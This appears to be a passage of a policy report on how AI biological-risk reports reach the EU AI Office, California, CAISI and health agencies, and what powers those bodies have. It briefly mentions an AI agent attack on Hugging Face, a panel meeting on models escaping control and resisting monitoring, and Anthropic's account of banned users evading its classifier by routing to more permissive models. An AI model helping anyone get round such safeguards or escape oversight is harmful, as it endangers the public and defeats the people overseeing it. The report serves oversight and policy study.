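The Office started small and has grown steadily. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports about 85 staff at the end of 2024, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wanted more than 200 people in the Office's compliance and safety units alone by the end of 2025. Published figures suggest that the Office as a whole has still not reached that number.

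Leadership posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's creation in mid-2024 until late 2025. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the appointment on 19 December 2025. Applications for the post of scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant a year later.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found recent job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Office's salaries are less discouraging for biologists. Transformer calls them decent by academic standards, and a virologist is more likely to be weighing the Office against a university than against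 OpenAI. The pay gap matters most for people who combine biology with experience testing language models, since AI companies want them too.

The Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens, which excludes many of these people, including British and American biosecurity specialists who don't also hold EU citizenship. Recruiters also face political pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states, although one consultant told Transformer that he doubted there was a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that very few Europeans had the right AI skills, and that many of those who did moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

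The Office has also lost staff, including at least two who moved to Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Transformer. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left.

The latest recruitment round is larger. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission planned 40 new positions and had advertised contract posts in two of the Office's units. Fortune (2026) wrote on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the same posts, or Fortune may have mistakenly counted the existing safety unit's staff. It is unclear how many of the recruits have started work or whether the Commission looked for biologists.

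A separate competition seems unlikely to bring in many life scientists. The EU's personnel office is recruiting 240 AI specialists for the EU's institutions, at a starting salary of €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year. insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* lists eligible degrees in AI, data science, computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, among others, but none in a life science. Applications closed on 13 October 2026, and candidates then face several rounds of tests, so any recruits who join the AI Office will probably not start until 2027.

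### The CBRN contract

The Office has bought some of the expertise it lacks. In July 2025 it opened a €9 million tender for technical help with assessing general-purpose models. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) describes six lots, the first of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other five cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider social risks, and tests of how models behave as autonomous agents.

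FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its 3 February announcement, names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. SecureBio provides biological expertise, and SaferAI models risks. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN threats, and Equistamp for test engineering.

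Over three years, the group is to:

- hold workshops with the Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds;
- develop evaluation tools and help standardise how companies report CBRN risks;
- attack models to see how much they could help someone who wants a weapon;
- brief the Commission regularly on new models, testing methods, safeguards and incidents.

Risk models and thresholds agreed in advance would help fill gaps in the safety unit's capacity. A risk model sets out the steps an attacker would have to complete, so an official can see whether a capability described in a Model Report removes an important obstacle or a trivial one. Agreed thresholds would make it harder for a company to argue later that a worrying score was acceptable.

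SecureBio (2026) says its part will be to supply existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats they miss, and measure how human experts perform on the tests. The expert scores may be the most useful of these contributions, because a model's score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing whether practising virologists score 20% or 90%.

The existing tests can be ready quickly, but new ones take longer. If new biological tests under the EU contract take 20 months, as Scale AI's chemistry benchmark did, they would arrive around October 2027, more than halfway through the contract's term. Neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio has given dates for individual deliverables.

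Money is another constraint. If the Commission divided the €9 million evenly, the CBRN lot would receive €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for six organisations. That could pay for a few specialists and some computing, but a laboratory trial with more than 150 participants would probably use up much of it. The CBRN lot may receive more than an even share, but it would need a much larger one to ease this constraint.

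Choosing SecureBio also has a drawback, because leading developers already cite its benchmarks and it had an earlier contract for biological evaluations with CAISI. Few organisations can do this work, so the overlap is understandable. But if the Virology Capabilities Test omits a skill that matters to an attacker, the developer and the American and European evaluators could all miss it. The Office would catch a developer that misreported its score, but it would be less likely to notice a gap in the test itself.

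The contract's published terms mainly cover building and running tests. Neither winner mentions reading Model Reports, although Werner says each of the lots on specific risks includes technical support for audits, which could include reading them. If the consortium's biologists cannot see the reports, they can tell the Office what a model does in their own tests but not whether the developer's justification for releasing it makes sense.

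### The Scientific Panel and the Joint Research Centre

The AI Act also gives the Office a panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists their experience as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. The list includes no life science, although individual members may have worked on biosecurity. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members come from the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

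The panel of outside experts can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning, when it identifies a systemic risk from a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The Office then decides what to do about it. Alerts let the panel raise dangers that officials have missed, but for biological risks this works only if someone on the panel can recognise the danger and has seen the evidence for it.

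Members of the Scientific Panel could work from public system cards, but these leave out the most informative material. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, members may not take instructions from anyone and must keep what they learn confidential. The Office could therefore show them a Model Report without making it public, but it has not disclosed whether it does. Members also have other jobs, mostly in universities, so the Office could not expect all of them to read every report.

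The independence rules make biologists harder to find. A member may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one during the term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This protection is sensible, but it excludes outside biologists who continue to red-team models for developers. These biologists are among the few who have seen how a model handles dangerous questions with its safeguards off.

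So far the panel's known activity has concerned risks other than biological ones. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. If the July hack of Hugging Face prompted the meeting, the response took nearly three months. That is reasonable for considering a new kind of danger, but developers could bring several models to market in that time.

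The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is another source of expertise. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts who advised on the AI Act. Their six studies deal mostly with how to decide which models pose a systemic risk, for instance by computing power or number of users. This work helps determine who has to send a Model Report, but not how to assess the biology in one.

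One of the six, by Vanschoren, does propose that evaluators start with tests that need few resources and save the more demanding ones for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. An office with few biologists could then concentrate them on a handful of models. The initial tests would have to include biology, since general scores can miss a specific danger. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity benchmarks as quite mature, but says efforts to evaluate CBRN risks were still under way.

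### What happens to a Model Report

The Commission has not published a procedure for reading Model Reports. The safety unit presumably receives them, since it supervises how developers handle systemic risk. It is not known whether one official reads the whole report or specialists divide it by subject, or whether a biologist sees the CBRN chapter.

The unit's existing staff can do an important part of the job. Someone with a technical background can check whether the developer ran each test often enough, switched off the safeguards and supplied the random samples that the Code requires. They could also follow up a report that users had broken a model's safeguards, which is close to ordinary cybersecurity work. Judging the biological argument is harder, because it takes a virologist to tell whether a model's remaining errors would stop an attacker.

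To make that judgement, the Office would also want to know what real attackers have tried. National security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, so their intelligence services hold much of this knowledge. Nemesys Insights may be able to supply some of it from open sources. There is no public sign of an arrangement that would let the safety unit compare a Model Report with classified information.

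The full report may also arrive only on the day of release or later, so the Office will often be reading it while Europeans are already using the model. The Office could learn more through informal contact before release, but its authority during that period is less certain. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times finding that the Act generally exempts testing done before release, which made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face hack. A dangerous result from a laboratory trial of a model might raise similar doubts until the developer brought the model to market.

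The Office seems to send comments back to developers, at least informally. Delescluse said in early 2026 that his unit was in talks with most providers of the most advanced models. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with them (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, called the Office's approach before August 2026 very cooperative.

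Informal conversations suit a small team because a company can answer by telephone a question that would take weeks to settle in writing. They also leave little for outsiders to examine. If an official asked a developer to repeat a virology test and the developer agreed, the public would probably never hear of it, and so could not tell whether officials had made such a request.

It is also unclear whether companies tell the Office about incidents in time. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An earlier Euractiv story reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification followed the blog post.

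### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

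The larger batch went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other batch was about safety, and Virkkunen described its contents to Euractiv. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

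Virkkunen did not mention biological risk, but the requests are not public. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating such risks. Those questions may have covered biological risk.

Even the questions Virkkunen described bear on biological risk only indirectly. Thieves who copied a model could remove its safeguards and ask it anything. Monitoring would let a company notice a customer who repeatedly sought help with a pathogen. The Office could learn from the answers whether protections exist, which its cybersecurity staff are well placed to assess, but not how much help a model could give if those protections failed.

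Some developers received no request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The Office may have read their reports carefully and already had its answers, or those developers may just have been more willing to talk. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell which companies the Office had doubts about.

On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over a long period. An embedded biologist could watch an uplift trial as it happened and would know which results the company left out of its report. The workshop will consider what qualifications evaluators need, what they may publish, and which risks suit this approach. Because these questions are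 still open, the Office is unlikely to have embedded evaluators soon.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute has the opposite strengths to the EU AI Office. It employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. It also has a chemical and biological team, and it was buying specialised tests 19 months before the EU's CBRN contract. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a government procurement notice from July 2024, records a contract called "LLM Bio Benchmarking". Stotles' *AI Safety Institute* describes the aim as a set of automated benchmarks covering "the full range of relevant ChemBio LLM capabilities".

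| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit (2026) | About 250, about 90 of them technical (August 2025) |
| Early funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical posts |
| Biological expertise | Mostly through a three-year contract announced in February 2026 | Chemical and biological team, plus outside contracts |
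| Reports from developers | Model Reports and serious-incident reports | None that the law requires |
| Access to models | The Office can demand it | Developers decide |

The institute grew faster partly because its founders freed it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy, including pay limits. Its staff can also concentrate on advanced models, while the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, by Transformer's count, and most of its people work outside the safety unit. Comparing total staff, 250 with 140, therefore understates the difference.

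No law requires developers to file reports with the institute or let it test their models. Developers have often agreed to testing, and they benefit because a competent outside team can find problems before customers or attackers do. But a company that expected an embarrassing biological result could decline, delay or offer a version with its safeguards still on, and the institute could not compel it to provide full access.

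The AI Office could require a company to provide its evidence, but to use that power well it has to know what to ask for. A request for all evidence on biological risk might bring thousands of pages that nobody in the safety unit could interpret. A virologist would ask how many novices got living cells to grow, where the others failed, and what the model told them when they failed. The company would have to answer either request, but only the virologist's questions would be likely to expose a weak argument.

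Each body could supply what the other lacks. In the autumn, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. British scientists could help the Office decide what to demand from a developer, or run tests alongside FAR.AI's consortium. The Office would find it harder to show them a Model Report, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU and the reports contain commercial secrets. It could ask for the developer's consent, but then sharing the report, the most important step, would again be voluntary.

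## Routes from the recipients to health and biodefense agencies

Cal OES, CAISI and the AI Office all depend on other bodies to trace an outbreak, investigate a suspect or prepare a vaccine. A recipient can involve one of these bodies only if the law permits it to share the report, its staff have a procedure for when to do so and whom to contact, and someone at the other body can understand the report and has time to read it.

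*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a successful route, in which news of bird flu infections reached someone who knew what to look for and could get the data. Raj Panjabi recalls learning in 2023 that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency. With health officials, they compared data from nearby emergency rooms with previous years, found no unusual rise and did not disturb the president. Panjabi argues that nobody has made comparable agreements for AI and biology.

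### What California may forward

SB 53 lets California forward only some filings. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the text, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" critical safety incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Cal OES could therefore send a report of an AI-assisted attack to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the state's Department of Public Health.

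It never has to do so. The clause sets no deadline, names no agency and requires the same weighing of risks even in an emergency. Officials could cite public safety as a reason either to share or to withhold details of a biological attack, since those details might help doctors treat the victims and might also help someone else repeat the attack.

The list of destinations leaves out bodies that might need the report first. County and city health departments do much of the outbreak tracing in California, but they are not state agencies. Cal OES could reach them through the state health department, which would add another handover. The list also omits other states, foreign governments, and private companies such as suppliers of synthetic DNA. Officials may also hesitate to send reports to federal agencies, because a copy held there would lose the protection of California's public records exemption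 and fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets.

The clause does not list the internal-use summaries, which matter most for biology and which only "personnel with a specific need to know" may see. Cal OES therefore has a weaker legal basis for sharing them than for sharing any other filing. A cautious lawyer would conclude that it may not forward them, because legislators listed the filings that officials can pass on and left these out. Another lawyer could argue that a virologist at the state health department needs to know, and that "personnel" does not have to mean Cal OES's own employees. Legislators could settle the question by adding a few words to the clause.

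California's procedure was also unfinished in August, when Cal-CSIC was still writing it with a group of partners that included no health agency.

### CAISI and the other federal departments

CAISI can involve other agencies earlier, through joint tests and the TRAINS task force. The terms each developer accepted probably determine how much of what it learns CAISI may share outside that group. A company might let an Energy Department scientist watch a test but object if a health agency circulated the results.

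The task force's known purpose is testing, not responding to bad results. It is unclear whether its members have agreed who would take charge if, for example, CAISI found that a model due for release in ten days could guide a novice through making a virus. It is also unclear whether CAISI has separate written arrangements with the health, homeland security, energy or defense departments.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, gave federal agencies written assignments in this area. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) quotes two of them. The Energy Department was to build tools for judging whether AI outputs might represent biological or other threats. Homeland Security was to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, consulting the Energy Department, AI companies and outside evaluators.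 Even then, the paper described federal agencies' ownership of AI risks as "nascent".

### The AI Office and Europe's health bodies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. So is one of its most likely partners, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department that prepares the EU for health crises. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which monitors infectious diseases, and Europol, which supports national police forces, are separate agencies. Member states control the hospitals, police and intelligence services that would carry out most of the response to an emergency.

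Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but this duty does not affect the exchange of information and warnings between the Commission and national authorities. The Office therefore seems free to warn a member state about a biological danger. It is less clear whether the Office may share a full Model Report, which contains much more than a warning, with the ECDC or Europol.

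The EU also has an early-warning system through which the Commission, the ECDC and national health authorities alert one another to serious cross-border health threats. It was designed for events such as outbreaks, so a chatbot's high score on a virology test would not fit easily into it, and a health official who received such an alert might not know how to respond. It is unclear whether the AI Office has agreed to use this system, or has a written procedure for contacting HERA, the ECDC, Europol or national authorities about a Model Report.

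### The receiving end in Washington

No single federal authority has ever been responsible for biological security in the United States. Several agencies have overlapping mandates, and a White House team helped coordinate them under President Biden. The team had as many as 30 people by the end of his term, according to an August 2026 Washington Post story. ChinaTechNews' *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), which includes the story's opening, attributes the figure to three former officials, two of whom had worked for both Biden and Trump.

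After Trump returned to office, the team shrank so far that at times nobody worked only on biological threats. The Daily Beast, relaying the Post, describes the people who have covered the subject since:

- a junior fellow without a security clearance;
- an Air Force doctor who otherwise advises the White House medical office;
- a part-time researcher, from the research organisation RAND according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*;
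- two CIA employees with little expertise in biosecurity.

That makes five people, not all of them full-time. The fellow could not lawfully compare a company's report with a classified assessment of a foreign weapons program. The CIA employees presumably could, but might need help with the biology.

The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Agency, according to The Daily Beast, and broke up teams that worked on biological threats at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Some of their members may still work for the government, but a recipient with the old teams on its contact list would have to find out where those people went and whether they still work on biological threats.

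The Department of Health and Human Services and the FBI still employ people who understand pathogens and biological attacks. The White House cuts mostly affected the coordinators, who could decide which agency should handle a report and check that it did. Without them, each agency can reasonably assume that another is handling the report.

By August the administration was trying to rebuild. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* links the effort to fears that AI could enable biological attacks. UNN reports that a former health official who led the accelerated development of a coronavirus vaccine is now helping the Pentagon use AI to prepare for pandemics and biological warfare. Specialists there are analysing billions of possible antibody changes. Their work could shorten the wait for a treatment after an attack, but it does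 not provide staff to read risk reports.

A White House spokesperson told the Post that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", and that it had been developing policy for more than a year, including in its 2025 AI Action Plan. The quoted reply does not address the staffing figures. On 2 September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies, so outside specialists evidently thought the rebuilding had not gone far enough.

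The exact size of the cut is uncertain, because all the staffing details come from one newspaper story that relied heavily on anonymous former officials, and "as many as 30" describes a peak. The loss of capacity is better established, because the administration's own effort to rebuild implies it.

### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. No law specifies who should receive such a warning. The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

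One case began in May, when Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists and hid where its traffic came from.

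Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, and shared its findings with "affected AI labs and government authorities". It did not name an agency or a country, or mention any response. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using new identities to develop the platform further. The platform now sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya research also continued.

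A company can close accounts, but only a government can question a foreign ministry, watch an institute or stop a shipment. A government may have done one of these things without disclosing it, since officials would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's warning reached a biologist.

The other four accounts contain even less about whom the company told.

| Research | Claude's part | Outside bodies that Anthropic says it told |
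|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible | Requests blocked at first; later, editorial help | Affected AI labs and unnamed government authorities |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study planning and data analysis over several weeks, on Anthropic's weakest models | None mentioned |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | None mentioned |
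| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Help with a toxin collection and a system for optimising toxins | None mentioned |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research program | Research help, and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | None mentioned |

Anthropic may still have told someone about these four cases. The introduction to its report states that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not specify when it considered sharing appropriate. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* summarises the five cases as if the company had informed governments about all of them, but the accounts of the individual cases support that only for chikungunya.

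The gap matters most for bird flu. Anthropic believed the research was at a very early stage but that the group probably had physical access to virus samples. The virus does not yet spread efficiently between people, and Panjabi notes that such spread was the threshold he gave the national security adviser in 2023. A disease agency would want to know about a laboratory that might be approaching that threshold, because an accident could start an outbreak even if the scientists meant well. Anthropic discovered the work in May, and the public learned of it in September without the details a health official would need to identify the laboratory.

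Two experts read the report before publication, according to Volz's New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs under President Obama. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, briefly led the CDC in 2025. They have the background that the formal recipients lack, but both had already left government.

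Weber spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", but Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons. A grant application cannot settle this, and even truthful answers from the scientists might not, because they may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An intelligence service might know the institute's real purpose, but the office that coordinates America's intelligence agencies is among those that lost their biological teams.

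Sorting such cases would also be steady work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had military uses. To judge them all, an agency would need a biologist to read more than one a day from this company alone.

### OpenAI's briefings

OpenAI recently held a series of briefings on biological risk directly with the White House and half a dozen agencies, The Daily Beast reports. The Post attributed this to one unnamed source, and neither The Daily Beast nor UNN names the agencies. The Commerce Department may have been among them, but the briefings did not depend on any filing with the department.

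A briefing has advantages for a capability assessment. Government biologists can question the people who ran the tests, and the company may show them material it would be reluctant to put in writing. Several agencies also hear the same account at once, which none of the formal channels ensures. If specialists from the health and homeland security departments attended, those departments may have learned more from OpenAI in a few meetings than through SB 53 in its first eight months.

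The company also decides whom to invite, what to show and when. A specialist who misses the meeting may have no document to check, and officials who leave take what they learned with them. This is a particular problem at the White House, where the staff who cover biology keep changing. Cal OES and the AI Office cannot know whether OpenAI told federal officials more than it told them. A small developer, or an academic who has found something alarming about a model, could hardly arrange a similar series of meetings.

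### A single clearing point

O'Brien and colleagues proposed that Congress create a federal coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and send them to agencies that can respond. They adapted the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that others can fix it before attackers learn about it.

Under the proposed plan, a "finder", such as a developer, outside evaluator, independent researcher or government tester, would report a biological finding on a standard form. The coordinator's staff confirm that the finding concerns biology, judge how serious it is, and send it to a working group on biological weapons. All the group's members receive it at the same time and already know which other agencies they will work with. They verify the finding and plan a response. The Department of Health and Human Services could be a key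 member, and companies that make synthetic DNA could help. If the threat might kill hundreds of people or more, the matter goes to the president and the National Security Council.

Sending the report to a whole group makes sense for biological risks because different specialists would use it differently. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats detection, attribution and response as separate tasks. Given a warning that a model can help modify a particular virus, one official might decide what to look for in patient samples and another might decide which treatments to stockpile.

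O'Brien and colleagues propose ranking reports with the method that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. CISA's staff decide whether to track a problem, attend to it or act on it. Agencies would first have to agree on definitions, since one might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

They estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to process 100 to 1,000 reports, or seven to 67 per employee. Staff would have time to sort the reports carefully but not to repeat the tests. The budget would be close to CAISI's annual appropriation.

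O'Brien and colleagues considered four places to put the office: Commerce's export-control bureau, CAISI (under its earlier name), CISA, and an Energy Department office for emerging technologies. Companies might be less afraid to talk to CAISI because it is not a regulator. CISA already runs a system for sharing information about cyber threats, and the Energy Department has classified facilities for testing models. None of the four is a health agency. That is defensible for an office that mainly sorts reports about AI, but the biological judgement would depend entirely on the working group.

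The coordinator would also need stronger legal powers than the recipients have now. Companies worry that an agency will leak their secrets, penalise them or damage their reputation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest legal protections modelled on a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information. The industry may not resist reporting itself. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to continually disclose test results, risks and incidents.

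SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so developers might stop sending incident reports to the state. Cal OES would then have to ask the federal government for copies.

The cybersecurity model transfers imperfectly to biology. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, while a vaccine takes months at best, so a few weeks' private warning achieves less. DNA suppliers, however, could tighten their screening sooner. The coordinator might be more useful for tracking gradual change. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that a system that reacts only to sudden jumps could miss a danger that grows in small steps. One example would be a series of reports that each describe a model as only modestly better than the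 last.

The plan also covers capabilities rather than suspicious customers. It would include what Anthropic's five cases revealed about Claude's abilities, but not necessarily the fact that a military institute wanted to use those abilities. Congress would have to explicitly add reports of suspected misuse.

### Whether a hub would slow things down

Someone at the hub has to read each report and decide where to send it. This wastes time when the company already knows the right official, but may save a lot of time when it doesn't.

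Suppose the hub takes a day to sort each report, and a sender without contacts needs a week to find the right agency. The hub would then save time on average if more than one sender in seven lacked contacts. These numbers are only illustrative, but the objection depends on how many senders lack contacts. OpenAI evidently knows whom to call. An independent researcher usually would not, and Cal OES might not either, since it has permission to write to "the federal government" but no address for biological reports.

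Averages are a poor guide when a developer suspects that a customer is preparing an attack. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe the hub as a minimum that does not replace direct contact. A company could still warn someone at the health department directly. This answers most of the objection if the company also sends the hub a copy of the warning. Otherwise the hub would have incomplete information, and two agencies might each think the other had taken the case.

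A day's delay matters little for a capability assessment. The hub would have a view across companies and industries that no current recipient has. Panjabi is watching for three signs of growing danger: a person without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement, an order for a dangerous DNA sequence designed by AI, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience. A developer might notice the first, a DNA supplier the second, and researchers running a trial the third. Cal OES, CAISI and the AI Office get most of their information from AI developers, so they could easily miss the connection between these signs.

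The lack of people to receive the hub's reports is a bigger worry than delay. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024, when agencies had orders to work on AI risks and the White House had a biosecurity team. A hub created today might forward a report within hours to a working group whose members had no time to read it. The government could instead use the same $8 million to employ about 22 specialists in the agencies that would have to respond, based on IFP's estimate of what a technical employee costs CAISI.

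The government could act before Congress settles the whole design. O'Brien and colleagues note that the president could appoint the working groups' lead agencies by executive order. A biological group with one agency in charge, a duty officer and a published address would give Cal OES and CAISI somewhere to send reports in the meantime.

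## What a recipient can order or do after reading a report

An official who believes a risk report can try to get the model changed or to protect people from someone who misuses it. The powers of the agencies that receive these reports nearly all concern the developer, and they vary widely. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, while California can mainly fine a company for paperwork violations. Police and health authorities hold most of the powers to protect people from misuse.

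### The EU: questions, tests and withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce its powers under the AI Act. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to supply documents and information by a set date. Under Article 92 it can test the model, appoint outside experts, and demand access to the source code. It can use Article 92 when documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel.

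Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores a request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access to its model or supplies misleading information.

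The amount of evidence the Commission needs depends on what it asks for. It can demand new safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Act requires only that withdrawing a model be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the Commission could order a withdrawal based on a Model Report, without the evaluation it would need to order a better filter. It would probably hesitate, because the company could go to court and the judges would want to see the evidence.

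The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. It can also negotiate with the company and make the company's commitments legally binding. Its only known formal steps so far are the information requests of August 2026, so nobody has seen how fast it would act against a dangerous model.

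### California: fines and a lawsuit

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't publish or report what the law requires, or if it makes materially false statements about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the Attorney General can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they aren't named in the penalty clause.

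A company that accurately reported a frightening test result would have committed no violation, so the state could not penalise it for the result. The Act comes closest to regulating the model itself in a clause that penalises large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. If a company had promised not to release a model above some biological threshold without certain safeguards, and then released it without them, the Attorney General could seek a fine, but the company could keep the model on sale.

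A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has revenue of $500 million. California Political Review's *AI Kill-Switch Folly* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the state's AI policy, flippantly compares the fine to a company's spending on snacks. The fine is indeed small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

The Attorney General can also use older laws that aren't about AI. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI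 replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

A court order could do what SB 53 cannot, but getting one is slow. The hack took place in July. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued in mid-November, four months after the hack. No court has yet tested the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A biological case would face the same delay, and would be harder to bring if nobody had yet been harmed.

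### Commerce: requests and an export order

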